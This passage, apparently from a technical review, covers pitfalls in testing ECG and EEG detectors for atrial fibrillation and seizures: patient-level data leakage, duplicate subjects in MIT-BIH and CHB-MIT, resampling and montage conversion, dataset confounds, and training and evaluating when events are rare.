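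| Network, smallest first | Parkinson's, plain → nested | Dementia, plain → nested | Fist movement, plain → nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99 → 88 | 88 → 63 | 59 → 54 |
| EEGNet | 98 → 77 | 94 → 60 | 54 → 52 |
| DeepConvNet | 100 → 82 | 91 → 52 | 59 → 52 |
| T-ResNet | 91 → 70 | 74 → 45 | 49 → 46 |

The leak changed the networks' ranking as well as their scores. On Parkinson's disease, DeepConvNet ranked first under plain cross-validation, but the smallest network ranked first under nested cross-validation, so a team that compared designs with the plain method would have picked the wrong one.

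For seizures, the first column is probably the best guide, because each person in it supplies every label, as in seizure data. The losses in that column are 2 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 40 in the disease columns. If all of one person's windows carry the same label, the network can score 100% on that person just because training stopped when it happened to be giving nearly everything that label.

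The nested scores could also be too low. In nested leave-one-subject-out, a single validation person determines when training stops, and that person may not represent everybody else well. Del Pup and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison can't show whether the plain scores are too high or the nested scores too low. When they used groups of people instead of individuals, the gap was smaller but usually in the same direction, with the nested median beating the plain score in only 26 of 120 comparisons. In a preliminary extra analysis with another layer of held-out people, they also found that the plain scores were too high.

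They also warn that a score can be wrong even when developers set aside a separate validation group and keep the test people out of training. Someone who tried every possible validation person for each test person and kept the best result would get DeepConvNet back to 100% on Parkinson's disease and 99% on dementia.

### The split of the MIT-BIH heartbeats

ECG researchers faced this problem two decades ago. In *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004) sorted single heartbeats into five classes, which is a different task from finding episodes of AF. They used the 44 recordings in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database that came from people without a pacemaker, all made with portable recorders. They trained on 22 of the recordings, now known as DS1, and tested on the other 22, DS2.

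Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, explain that a convention was necessary because the industry standard for testing arrhythmia detectors names the databases and scores to use but doesn't specify how to divide the patients. Researchers who put beats from one patient in both the training and test sets could report results close to 100%. De Chazal and colleagues first separated odd-numbered from even-numbered recordings, then swapped some to balance the classes. The balance is only approximate, with 1,837 supraventricular ectopic beats (early beats that start in or near the atria) in DS2 and 944 in DS1.

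A paper from May 2026 gives a clear measure of what the convention prevents. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, trained one of their comparison models, a convolutional network, under both kinds of split. The figures are recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

| Kind of beat | Split by recording (DS1/DS2) | Beats split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular ectopic | 9.7% | 90.0% |
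| Fusion (a normal and a ventricular beat merged) | 0.5% | 87.5% |

DS2 contains 388 fusion beats, so 0.5% is two of them. With the random split, the same design looks nearly ready for use.

Overall accuracy hides most of this. Silva and colleagues describe a network by Xing and colleagues that reached 98.26% accuracy with a random 70:30 split and 92.07% on new patients. That six-point loss is more serious than it looks, because calling every beat in DS2 normal would score 89.0%.

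For AF, a random split probably inflates scores most in datasets that mix people who are always in AF with people who never are, as it did for Alzheimer's disease.

### When patients may appear on both sides

Two papers from 2017 disagree about dividing data by patient. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb and colleagues argued that a test should match how the tool will be used. If new people will wear a watch, it must be tested on people whose data were not used to train it. Part of their evidence came from smartphone recordings of movement. Brookshire and colleagues cite them for the point that the bias can be worse in studies with fewer participants.

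Little and colleagues replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* that a subject-level split isn't automatically the right one. They argued that a low score on new people doesn't prove the classifier had been recognising the people it was trained on, because it may have trained on too few people to cover the variety among patients. Holding people out, they said, makes this worse by removing whole patterns from the training set. They also objected that leaving out entire people can break cross-validation's assumption that training and test data have the same distribution.

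The shuffled-label test by Chaibub Neto and colleagues can help determine which explanation fits a given dataset. The explanation hardly matters to someone choosing a detector, because the detector does badly on new patients whether it memorised its old ones or trained on too few. The objection about distributions is a reason to divide by patient here, because the buyer needs a measurement of the difference between old and new patients. Little and colleagues' argument is more useful to the developer, who has to decide whether to look for more patients or remove a shortcut.

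A within-patient split is the right choice when the detector will train on the wearer's own recordings. The test recordings must then come after the training recordings, because the detector has to find that person's later seizures. Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2023), in *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection*, compared such personal models with general ones on the hospital recordings in CHB-MIT, and the general models did worse. Both results are valid, but a paper that reports only the personal score doesn't show how well the detector would work on a new patient.

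The other good use is to measure the cross-patient gap, which also requires testing on new recordings from the training patients. The 14-point difference that Brookshire and colleagues found is a rough estimate of this gap, but it is too high because their window-level split also put pieces of the same seizure in both the training and test sets.

### Leaks that survive a subject-level split

Recordings 201 and 202 are the two in the MIT-BIH database that come from one person, according to Moody and Mark. De Chazal's division, the best-known patient-level split in the field, puts 201 in the training half and 202 in the test half, as Silva and colleagues point out, so the same patient appears in both halves. Researchers still use this split unchanged. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) lists both recordings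 in their usual halves and also counts 47 patients for the 48 recordings. *DeepArrhythmia* describes the split as subject-disjoint.

The leak has a limited effect because 202 is one of 22 test recordings. Even if the leak raised its score from 50% to 100%, the average over recordings would rise by only 2.3 points. Moving 202 into the training half would fix the problem but make new results slightly less comparable with twenty years of published ones. Authors could report results for both splits.

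CHB-MIT has the same flaw. The same girl is both chb01 and chb21, as Guttag notes on the dataset's page. Pale and colleagues count 24 subjects, which suggests that they treated her as two people. If so, the general model they tested on chb01 had chb21 in its training data. *BIDS CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Dan, 2023) repackages the recordings with chb21 as a second session of the first patient, so splitting that version by patient avoids the mistake.

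AF datasets often contain several excerpts from each patient. The 1,424 recordings in CPSC2021 come from far fewer people, so dividing them by recording would put most patients in both the training and test sets. The same problem arises with PhysioNet's *St.-Petersburg Institute of Cardiological Technics 12-lead Arrhythmia Database*, whose 75 half-hour recordings come from 32 Holter records. Some patients also appear in more than one dataset. The AF Termination Challenge Database consists of one-minute excerpts from LTAFDB, according to PhysioNet. The 50 recordings in PhysioNet's *Brno University of Technology ECG Signal Database with Annotations of P Wave* come from LTAFDB and two MIT-BIH databases. A team that trains on LTAFDB and tests on either of these two databases may think it has run an external test even though some of the test patients were in the training data.

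#### Overlapping windows

Overlapping windows are harmless if all of a patient's windows stay on the same side of the split. Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, cut the seizures in CHB-MIT into one-second windows that overlap by 80%, which gives the network more seizure examples, and they split by subject. If they had split the same windows randomly 80:20, nearly every one in the test set would have contained signal that the network had trained on. Each window shares signal with the four before it and the four after it, and the chance that all eight would fall in the test set along with it is 0.2 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 390,000.

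In a within-patient split by time, the developer should leave a gap of at least one window between the training and test periods. A gap of several hours is better, since seizures come in clusters.

#### Computing things before the split

Suppose that a developer has ten patients, five with AF and five without, and 1,000 features that have nothing to do with AF. Each feature has a 1 in 126 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about eight of the 1,000 will do so. If the developer picks those eight using all ten patients and then runs a careful leave-one-subject-out test, the detector will look close to perfect, but it will do no better than chance on an eleventh patient. The developer can avoid this by choosing the features again in every round of the cross-validation, without the test patient.

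Scaling can cause a milder form of leakage. If a developer subtracts the average of the whole dataset from every recording, a little information about the test patients gets into training, but no labels do. Kartali and colleagues scaled each recording by its own average and spread, which keeps patients' data separate. A live device can't do exactly the same, because it doesn't yet have the rest of the day's signal.

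#### Choosing thresholds and patients by their test scores

Kartali and colleagues report 78% sensitivity with 1.59 false alarms per hour, or about 38 a day, from a ten-fold test divided by subject. But they also chose a separate threshold for each test patient, using that patient's own results, to detect as many seizures as possible. Nobody can do this for a new wearer before the seizures have happened. They disclose this, and they list the thresholds from a second version that balances misses against false alarms. Those range from 0.4 to 0.9, so no single threshold would have given these results. *DeepArrhythmia* uses a better procedure, setting its threshold on a portion of the training data held back for that purpose and then keeping it fixed.

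Removing difficult patients has a similar effect. Kartali and colleagues note that other studies left out four of the hardest CHB-MIT cases (chb06, chb12, chb14 and chb24). In their own results for single patients, the detector found an average of 69.3% of seizures over all 23 cases and 75.7% without those four. Excluding patients can be fair if the rule is set before scoring, for example that every seizure must last at least ten seconds, but setting a rule after seeing the scores is a way of choosing the test set.

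Kartali and colleagues also list the patients in each of their ten test groups, which few papers do. The list has chb07 in two groups and chb05 in none, although they write that every subject appears once. This is probably a misprint, but readers can notice it only because the paper includes the list.

#### Pretraining on the test patients

Developers may have pretrained a foundation model on the test patients' recordings before anyone divided the labelled data. The TUH seizure corpus, for instance, is part of a larger archive of EEGs from the same hospital, and developers often use that archive for pretraining. Pretraining usually involves no labels, so this leak is probably smaller than the others described here, but the model may still have learned patterns specific to the test patients.

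*DeepArrhythmia* kept test subjects out of fine-tuning, the choice of threshold, and the training of a small model to imitate a larger one. However, the part of the system that reads the ECG signal came pretrained, so a reader would also have to check whether its pretraining recordings included any test subjects. Researchers can avoid this overlap by removing test patients from the pretraining data or by testing on patients from a hospital that contributed nothing to it.

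### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Find the word "patient" or "subject" in the description of the split. "We used 80% of the data for training" nearly always means 80% of the windows.
2. Compare the number of people with the dataset's own page. A paper that counts 48 people in MIT-BIH or 24 in CHB-MIT has counted someone twice.
3. Look for a validation set. If there is none, find out what determined the stopping point, the threshold and the window length. If the test patients did, treat the score as an upper limit.
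4. Check whether the authors left anyone out, and whether they give a reason that doesn't depend on the results.
5. Make sure that scaling, feature selection and any copying of rare examples came after the split.
6. For a foundation model, look up the pretraining data and search it for the test dataset or its parent archive.
7. Be suspicious of accuracy above 99%, or of scores that barely differ between test groups. Real patients differ.
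8. Match the split to the claim. A within-patient score supports a claim about patients whose recordings the detector has trained on, and nobody else.

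## Reconciling sampling rates, channel layouts and recording lengths

Most public datasets have too few patients to train a detector well, so developers combine several, and the recordings rarely match. One ECG recorder stores 128 voltage readings a second and another stores 300. A hospital attaches 19 or more electrodes to the scalp, while a wearable has four. A recording can last ten seconds or a whole day. A neural network receives only a grid of numbers without units, so training produces no error even if the rows and columns mean different things in different datasets.

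### Sampling rates

In the four AF datasets that Taleshinosrati and colleagues used, a ten-second window holds 1,280 samples at 128 Hz (LTAFDB), 2,000 at 200 Hz (CPSC2021), 2,500 at 250 Hz (AFDB) or 3,000 at 300 Hz (CinC2017). Suppose a developer trains a detector on LTAFDB and runs it on a CinC2017 recording without resampling the recording. At 75 beats per minute, the R peaks are 0.8 seconds apart, which is 240 samples at 300 Hz. A program that assumes 128 Hz would calculate an interval of 1.875 seconds and a heart rate of 32 beats per minute. AF at 110 beats per minute would come out as 47, which hides the fast pulse that often accompanies AF. The ratio of the RR intervals' spread to their mean would not change, so a detector that used only this ratio would be unaffected.

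Sampling rates also differ between EEG datasets. Dan and colleagues list 250 Hz for SeizeIT1, 256 Hz for CHB-MIT, 512 Hz for Siena and anything from 250 to 1,000 Hz within the TUH corpus. Reading a Siena recording as if it were sampled at 256 Hz turns a 6 Hz seizure rhythm into a 3 Hz one. The same mistake with a SeizeIT1 recording turns a 6 Hz rhythm into a 6.14 Hz one, which is probably harmless.

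The remedy is resampling, which means recalculating the signal at a common rate. Dropping samples alone doesn't work, because a recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Suppose a Siena recording contains muscle activity at 120 Hz, and the developer keeps every fourth sample to get a rate of 128 Hz. The muscle wave completes almost one full cycle between the remaining samples, so they trace out a slow wave of 128 − 120 = 8 Hz. This error, called aliasing, is a problem here because many temporal lobe seizures start with a rhythm of about that frequency. An anti-alias filter prevents it by removing everything above half the new rate before the developer drops any samples.

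Converting from 300 to 128 Hz takes three steps, since 128/300 is 32/75:

1. Insert 31 zeros between each pair of neighbouring samples, which raises the rate to 9,600 Hz.
2. Apply a filter that removes everything above 64 Hz. This also replaces the zeros with a smooth curve.
3. Keep every 75th sample.

Taleshinosrati and colleagues used a polyphase filter, which gives the same result without calculating the samples that step 3 would throw away.

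Aliasing can also happen inside the recorder, where software can't undo it. *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* (2026) describes a Holter monitor, built into a shirt or belt, that samples at 250 Hz. According to the manufacturer's simulations, its analog filter still lets through about a third of the amplitude at 250 Hz. Muscle noise at 240 Hz would therefore appear in the recording as a 10 Hz wave, within the frequency range of the heartbeat signal, at roughly a third of its original amplitude.

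Upsampling a recording to a higher rate adds no information. A ten-second LTAFDB window converted to 500 Hz has 5,000 samples but still contains no signal above 64 Hz. Interpolation can, however, locate an R peak more finely than the original sample spacing of 7.8 milliseconds. The missing frequencies hardly matter for AF, since Taleshinosrati and colleagues discarded everything above 30 Hz.

### Converting between EEG montages

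An EEG channel is the difference between two voltages. In a referential montage, every electrode has the same reference, such as the average of all the electrodes (the common average). In a bipolar montage, each channel is the difference between two electrodes, usually neighbours.

Suppose three electrodes from front to back along the left temple, F7, T3 and T5, read 20, 50 and 30 microvolts against the reference. The bipolar channels, calculated by subtraction, are F7 − T3 = −30 and T3 − T5 = 20. Readings of 120, 150 and 130 would give the same two channels, so the original readings can't be worked out from the bipolar channels.

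*RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for stress-testing seizure detectors, includes a proof that a common average, which forces the readings to sum to zero, isn't enough to recover individual electrode readings from the standard hospital layout. This layout, the "double banana", makes 18 bipolar channels from 19 electrodes. The proof treats electrodes as points and channels as lines between them. The number of independent channels is the number of electrodes minus the number of separate groups that the lines form. The double banana has three groups, with eight electrodes on the left, eight on the right and three along the midline. That leaves 19 − 3 = 16 independent channels and one unknown offset per group, and the sum-to-zero rule removes only one of these three unknowns.

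The SzCORE format is the closest thing the field has to a standard input. Dan and colleagues specify the 19 electrodes of the international 10-20 system, in a fixed order, referenced to the common average and sampled at 256 Hz. They use zeros for any electrodes missing from TUH recordings. CHB-MIT can't be converted to this format because it contains only bipolar channels. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 challenge that used the format. None of the open-source entries could run on CHB-MIT, although six of the 20 methods had been trained on it. A team that wants to combine CHB-MIT with the other datasets has to convert the other datasets to bipolar channels.

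A loose electrode also affects the channels differently in each montage. If T3 goes flat in a referential recording, the channel F7 − T3 becomes F7 and T3 − T5 becomes inverted T5, and both still look like brain activity. The *RobustSeiz* software simulates the same fault in CHB-MIT by setting every channel that involves T3 to zero. Developers training a detector to cope with loose electrodes should therefore set the electrode's signal to zero before converting the montage. Electrode names can also cause errors, because newer recordings call T3 and T5 by the names T7 and P7.

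### From 19 electrodes to four

SeizeIT1 recordings use two electrodes behind each ear. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) reduces these to two bipolar channels, one across the head and one between the two electrodes on one side. Because recordings from wearable devices are scarce, researchers often simulate such a layout by deleting channels from hospital scalp EEG. Two studies from June 2026 did this with the TUH seizure corpus.

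*Reducing the Complexity of Deep Learning Models for EEG Analysis* (Shayestehroodi, Zilouchian Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 20 bipolar channels and then ran it on only some of them. The scores are areas under the curve in percent.

| Bipolar channels kept | Layouts tried | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 90.4 |
| 8 | 7 | 83.6 to 89.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.9 and 85.3 |
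| 2 | 2 | 74.7 and 77.4 |

The position of the channels mattered as much as their number, since the worst layout with eight channels did worse than both layouts with four. Shayestehroodi and colleagues recommend eight channels and report a loss of less than 1% in area under the curve. In their final version, which also stores the network's numbers less precisely, the area fell by 1.8 points, and the share of background windows that the network wrongly flagged rose from 14.7% to 19.2%. The drop at two channels may be overstated, because the network had never trained on so few.

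In *Low-Density EEG for Seizure Detection*, Stiehl, Wingert and colleagues (2026) trained on the reduced layout from the start. They used recordings from adult patients, kept only the four electrodes nearest the ears (T7 and P7 on the left, T8 and P8 on the right), and followed the corpus's official patient split. Their best network reached 85.9% on the test patients. At a specificity of about 75%, it detected 81% of focal and 88% of generalized seizure windows.

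They also compared a bipolar montage with one referenced to the average of the four electrodes, and neither was consistently better. The scores were 83.4% and 83.5% with one type of network, and 84.4% and 82.0% with another. This is expected from the electrode-counting argument, because the four bipolar channels connect all four electrodes into one group. The sum-to-zero rule therefore settles the only unknown offset here, and each montage can be calculated exactly from the other.

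A detector with an area under the curve of 85.9% is still far from a usable alarm. The network wrongly flagged about 23% of background windows, and at that rate it would flag nearly 10,000 two-second windows a day before any smoothing. The simulation also leaves out the difficulties of wearing a device. Stiehl and colleagues note that artifacts at home cut the sensitivity of patient-adapted detectors to 23%, a third of their sensitivity in hospital.

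### Networks that accept any set of channels

Most networks need a fixed number of channels in a fixed order. Shayestehroodi and colleagues avoided this by applying the same filters to each channel separately and averaging the results, which works for any number of channels. But averaging dilutes focal seizures. If one channel shows a seizure and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.05 with 20 channels and 0.5 with two, so a single threshold can't suit both layouts.

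Attention computes a weight for each channel from the signal and can give most of the weight to the channel that shows the seizure. Researchers who record from electrodes inside the skull especially need such methods, because surgeons choose the electrode positions separately for each patient. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a network for these recordings that estimates from the signal which channels belong together and keeps this estimate stable from window to window. *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* (2025) presents an architecture that merges any number of channels into one representation, so a developer can pretrain on any dataset.

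The widest range so far is in *NOMAD-EEG* (2026), where one network of 12 million parameters processed layouts of 1 to 64 electrodes and segments of 1.4 to 30 seconds without changes to its design. It scored an area under the curve of 0.995 on the single-electrode Bonn dataset, but Bonn consists of short, selected excerpts, which are much easier to classify than a day of continuous recording from a wearable.

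A model that accepts a channel layout may still perform poorly on it. An entry called "Channel-adaptive", trained on three scalp datasets, detected only 6% of the seizures in the 2025 challenge.

### ECG leads

An ECG lead, like a bipolar EEG channel, measures the voltage between two points on the body. Moving the electrodes changes the height and shape of every wave but not the RR intervals.

Ben-Moshe, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *RawECGNet*, measured how much this matters. They trained a network to detect AF and atrial flutter in Holter recordings from 2,137 patients in Virginia, then tested it on other patients there and at hospitals in Israel and Japan. For comparison they ran ArNet2, an earlier network that takes only RR intervals. The scores are F1 on every lead:

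| Test patients | Lead | RawECGNet (full signal) | ArNet2 (RR intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (105) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | 2 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Israel (116) | CM5 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | CC5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | CM5R | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Japan (100) | CC5 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | NASA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The rows for different hospitals are hard to compare because AF was more common in Virginia, which by itself raises F1. The rows within one hospital come from the same patients over the same hours, so they differ only because of the lead. In Israel, the full-signal network scored 3 points lower on CC5 than on CM5R and lost its advantage over RR intervals. Ben-Moshe and colleagues explain that CC5 is far from the right atrium and picks up little atrial activity. The network also missed many more flutter windows on CC5.

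A version trained on one lead did clearly worse at the two outside hospitals than a version trained on all three. A network trained on only one lead can fit wave shapes specific to that lead's position.

Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, ran a three-lead detector on a single-lead chest strap by copying its signal into all three inputs, without retraining. The network's 15,816 training recordings included no single-lead ECGs. The 116 patients had come to a Finnish emergency department with recent AF or flutter, and wore the strap alongside a three-lead Holter monitor that supplied the reference.

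The network detected 96.2% of the time spent in AF but only 55.8% of the time in flutter, with a specificity of 99.6%. Irregular intervals are visible from any position, so copying one lead into all three inputs does little harm to AF detection. Flutter often shows only in the atrial waves, and any feature that depends on a difference between leads is zero when the inputs are identical. Rantula and colleagues also suggest this lost spatial information as a cause, but they report no scores for the same network on the Holter's own three leads, so flutter may be hard for it to detect even with those leads. The patients mostly lay down, and most of the authors own shares in a company that makes ECG equipment. For AF, the result is still good evidence that a detector can work on a lead it never trained on.

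### Recording length

The length of a recording limits what anyone can find in it. Suppose that a patient has one two-hour episode of AF each week, at a random time:

| Recording | Chance of catching part of the episode |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds, once | 1.2% |
| 30 seconds, once | 1.2% |
| 24 hours | 15% |
| 30 seconds every 8 hours for a week | 25% |
| 7 days | 100% |

A thirty-second recording is no better than a ten-second one for detecting AF, but it makes the diagnosis more secure because it contains three times as many beats. Guidelines commonly require at least 30 seconds of AF on a single-lead ECG. Rantula and colleagues, whose network classifies ten-second segments, therefore discarded detections of fewer than three segments in a row. AF burden, the share of time a patient spends in AF, helps doctors judge the risk of stroke, but measuring it requires a long recording.

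A network that processes ten seconds at a time can make only limited use of a long recording. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) compared ECG foundation models on detecting sleep apnea, pauses in breathing that affect the heartbeat over minutes. The best model with ten-second inputs reached an area under the curve of 0.70, and one that could process longer stretches reached 0.93. Detecting AF needs less context. In the study of the garment Holter, windows of 1.5 and 3 minutes both gave 96.6% accuracy, and 6-minute windows gave slightly worse estimates of each patient's AF burden.

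#### How windows get their labels

Cardiologists labeled whole recordings in CinC2017, and Taleshinosrati and colleagues gave every window the label of its recording. A 30-second recording yields five ten-second windows, one starting every five seconds. If AF fills only the first ten seconds, the first window is all AF, the second is half AF, and the other three contain none but still carry the AF label. The network then learns to classify some normal rhythm as AF.

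When annotators have marked where each rhythm starts and stops, a developer can label windows more precisely, but some windows contain two rhythms. Taleshinosrati and colleagues kept only windows that lie entirely within one rhythm. This gives clean labels but makes the test easier than real use, where the device also has to handle windows in which the rhythm changes. Ben-Moshe and colleagues labeled each 30-second window with its most common rhythm, which drops a 14-second burst of AF from the labels. Their two networks took different inputs, 30 seconds for one and 60 beats for the other, so the team compared the outputs in five-second steps and left out no test windows.

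Seizure labels can have artificial lengths too. SeizeIT1 comes with a neurologist's labels, which sometimes lack an end time, and an engineer's labels, which make every seizure exactly ten seconds long. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines* combines the two so that each seizure has an end time and lasts at least ten seconds. Training on the engineer's labels alone would teach a detector to treat most of a one-minute seizure as background.

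#### Short seizures in long windows

Suppose a seizure lasts seven seconds and doubles the amplitude of the EEG, which quadruples its power. In a ten-second window that contains the whole seizure, average power rises by 210%. In a 60-second window it rises by only 35%, which a change in alertness or a clenched jaw could also produce. If the developer labels each window by what fills most of it, the 60-second window is labeled as background, and the training data has no seizure label for this event.

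In the 2025 challenge, the seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms detected had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three quarters detected. Dan and colleagues suggest that brief seizures are shorter than the algorithms' windows, which ranged from 1 to 600 seconds. That can be only part of the explanation, because most of the windows lasted 25 seconds or less and would fit inside a 48-second seizure. Short seizures may also spread less and so produce a weaker signal at the scalp.

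### When the recorder gives away the answer

Recordings still carry traces of their source after conversion to the same rate, montage and length. Mains hum is at 60 Hz in Philadelphia, where the TUH recordings come from, and at 50 Hz in Siena and Leuven. Upsampled recordings have an empty band at high frequencies, and some TUH recordings have channels full of zeros. These traces become a problem when one dataset supplies most of the events, because a detector can learn to associate them with events.

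Dan and colleagues (2024) count 4,456 seizures in 6,797 hours across the four main scalp EEG datasets. TUH has 4,029 (90%) of these seizures in only 22% of the hours, because its makers selected recordings around events. It has 34 times as many seizures per hour as the other three datasets combined. If seizures last about equally long in every dataset, a rule that flags every TUH window and nothing else would have a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of about 78% and an area under the curve of about 0.84. That rule uses no information about seizures and is useless on a new patient. This is a source confound, in which the dataset a window comes from predicts its label.

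The four AF datasets have a milder version of this problem. If they were pooled, LTAFDB would supply about 80% of the AF windows but also 72% of all windows, so a model could infer much less about a window's label by recognising that it came from LTAFDB. Taleshinosrati and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate classifier on each dataset.

A developer who pools datasets can check for the confound in three ways:

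1. Train a classifier to name the dataset from windows without seizures, and test it on patients it has not trained on. If it does no better than chance, the detector has nothing to exploit. High accuracy shows only that the shortcut exists.
2. Calculate the detector's score within each dataset as well as over the pool. The rule that flags TUH scores 0.84 on the pool and exactly 0.5 inside every dataset. A large gap of this kind is the clearest sign that the detector recognises the source.
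3. Leave one dataset out of training and test on it. A poor result can also come from real differences between the patients, so this check is best done after the other two.

The direct fix is to take seizures and background in the same proportion from every dataset, so that recognizing which dataset a recording came from no longer helps a detector predict seizures. For the four EEG datasets, this would mean keeping about 156 of the 5,321 hours outside TUH. Most of the discarded hours would come from SeizeIT1, whose long, mostly uneventful recordings are the closest of the four to what a wearable records all day.

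## Training and testing when the event is rare

Most of what a wearable records is uneventful. The test set of the 2025 seizure detection challenge contains hospital scalp EEG from 65 patients in Denmark, with 398 seizures in 4,360 hours, or about one every 11 hours. If those seizures lasted 58 seconds on average, as in SeizeIT2, they fill about 0.15% of the recording. Even this rate is high, because the organisers included only patients who had a seizure on the ward. At home, many people with epilepsy have one seizure a month or fewer.

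The share of AF varies more between datasets. It fills 52.6% of the windows that Taleshinosrati and colleagues took from LTAFDB and 12.8% of those from CinC2017. AF is much rarer in screening. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for atrial fibrillation using an ECG monitoring patch*, gave adhesive patches to 9,998 people in rural China who were at least 60 and had no history of AF. They found AF in 444 people (4.4%). Of these, 249 had persistent AF, which one ordinary ECG at the start had detected in every case. The other 195 had paroxysmal AF and spent a median of 10% of the time in it. If that median is typical, AF filled only about 0.2% of the time recorded from participants without persistent AF.

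Other screening programmes have found similar or lower rates. Wong, Nguyen and Chow (2024), in *Global implementation and evaluation of atrial fibrillation screening*, reviewed 72 studies that had no comparison group. Of these, 18 found new AF in under 1% of people and 48 found it in 1 to 10%.

### How precision falls when the detector stays the same

Precision depends on the prevalence π as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

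precision = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

On the Holter recordings in AFDB, the best detector that Taleshinosrati and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 97.04% and a specificity of 99.11%. Holding both fixed gives:

| Share of windows with AF | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40.6% | AFDB | 98.7% |
| 12.8% | CinC2017 | 94.1% |
| 1% | Someone in AF for 14 minutes a day | 52.4% |
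| 0.2% | Screening, without the persistent cases | 17.9% |

A day contains 8,640 ten-second windows. The person in AF for 14 minutes gets about 84 correct flags and 76 false ones. Someone without AF gets 77 false flags. In practice specificity would probably fall too, because Taleshinosrati and colleagues left out windows with noise or other abnormal rhythms.

Watches reduce false alarms by requiring the irregular rhythm to persist. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, the Apple algorithm notifies the wearer only after at least five of six one-minute pulse readings within 48 hours are irregular, and the Fitbit algorithm requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. Apple's algorithm notified 0.52% of more than 400,000 people. Requiring persistence works well against isolated errors, such as a burst of noise, but less well for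 people with frequent ectopic beats, who get false detections one after another.

The winning detector in the 2025 challenge found 37% of seizures and raised 1.34 false alarms a day. Someone who has one seizure a month would get an average of 0.37 true alarms and about 40 false ones a month, so roughly one alarm in 110 would be right. Finding every seizure at the same false alarm rate would only raise this to one in 41. At 37% sensitivity, half the alarms would be right only if the detector raised no more than one false alarm every 81 days. Its precision in the challenge was 29%, but the patients there had about 2.2 seizures a day.

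The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the usual area measure, does not show this because it ignores prevalence. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) describes a detector for an electrical fault in the heart that appears in one of every 472 hospital ECGs in its data. The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.950, but its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was only 0.595. The test set had only 14 positive recordings, so both numbers are rough. Altman also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence.

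### Four ways to train on rare events

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The standard log loss is −log p for a seizure window and −log(1 − p) for a background window, where p is the network's estimate of the chance of a seizure. Ali, Angelova and Karmakar (2024), in *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset*, cut the dataset's hospital scalp EEG into five-second windows and got 1,985 with seizure and 683,433 without, a ratio of 1 to 344. On these windows, a network that always outputs 0.3% has an average loss of only 0.02, against 0.69 for one that always outputs 50%, yet it never raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Networks also train on small batches of windows, and at this ratio 91% of batches of 32 randomly drawn windows contain no seizure.

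#### Class weights

The developer multiplies the loss of each window by a weight that depends on its class. With N windows, N⁺ of them with seizure and N⁻ without, a common choice is N / (2N⁺) for seizure windows and N / (2N⁻) for the rest, which gives both classes the same total weight. On the CHB-MIT windows the weights are 172.7 and 0.50, so an error on a seizure window adds 344 times as much to the loss as an equally bad error on a background window. Taleshinosrati and colleagues weighted AF windows by the ratio of normal to AF windows and recalculated the ratio for every training fold.

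#### Undersampling

Developers can balance the training data by keeping all the seizure windows and only some of the background, which also makes training faster. Ali and colleagues did this and kept under three hours of background out of about 950, or roughly seven minutes per patient. A sample that small can easily miss chewing, a loose electrode or a particular stage of sleep, all of which occur in use. Their detector raised an average of 4.79 false alarms an hour.

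*Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* only partly balances the classes, with ten background windows for each seizure window, and uses class weights to correct for the remaining imbalance. Its detector for new patients takes ten background windows from every 15 minutes of the first day, so the sample includes both sleep and waking.

Another option is to draw a new sample throughout training. *DANCE* (2026) describes a network that reads 256 seconds at a time and picks each training window with a weight of

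w = 0.01 + 0.99 × min(1, 5 × o)

where o is the share of the window that contains seizure. A pure background window gets a weight of 0.01, one that is a tenth seizure gets 0.505, and one that is at least a fifth seizure gets 1. The network rarely trains on any given background window, but over many rounds it trains on a wide variety of them.

#### Oversampling

A developer can balance the training set by copying seizure windows until there are as many as background windows. Copies add no information, and a large network may memorise them. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) makes new examples instead. For each seizure window, it finds the most similar seizure windows (often five), chooses one, picks a random point on the line between the two windows' features, and adds that point to the training set as another seizure.

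Creating synthetic seizures by interpolating between recorded ones assumes that whatever lies between two seizures is also a seizure. That's doubtful when the two seizures come from different patients and look nothing alike. Ali and colleagues undersampled instead because they worried about creating patterns that no real seizure has.

#### Focal loss

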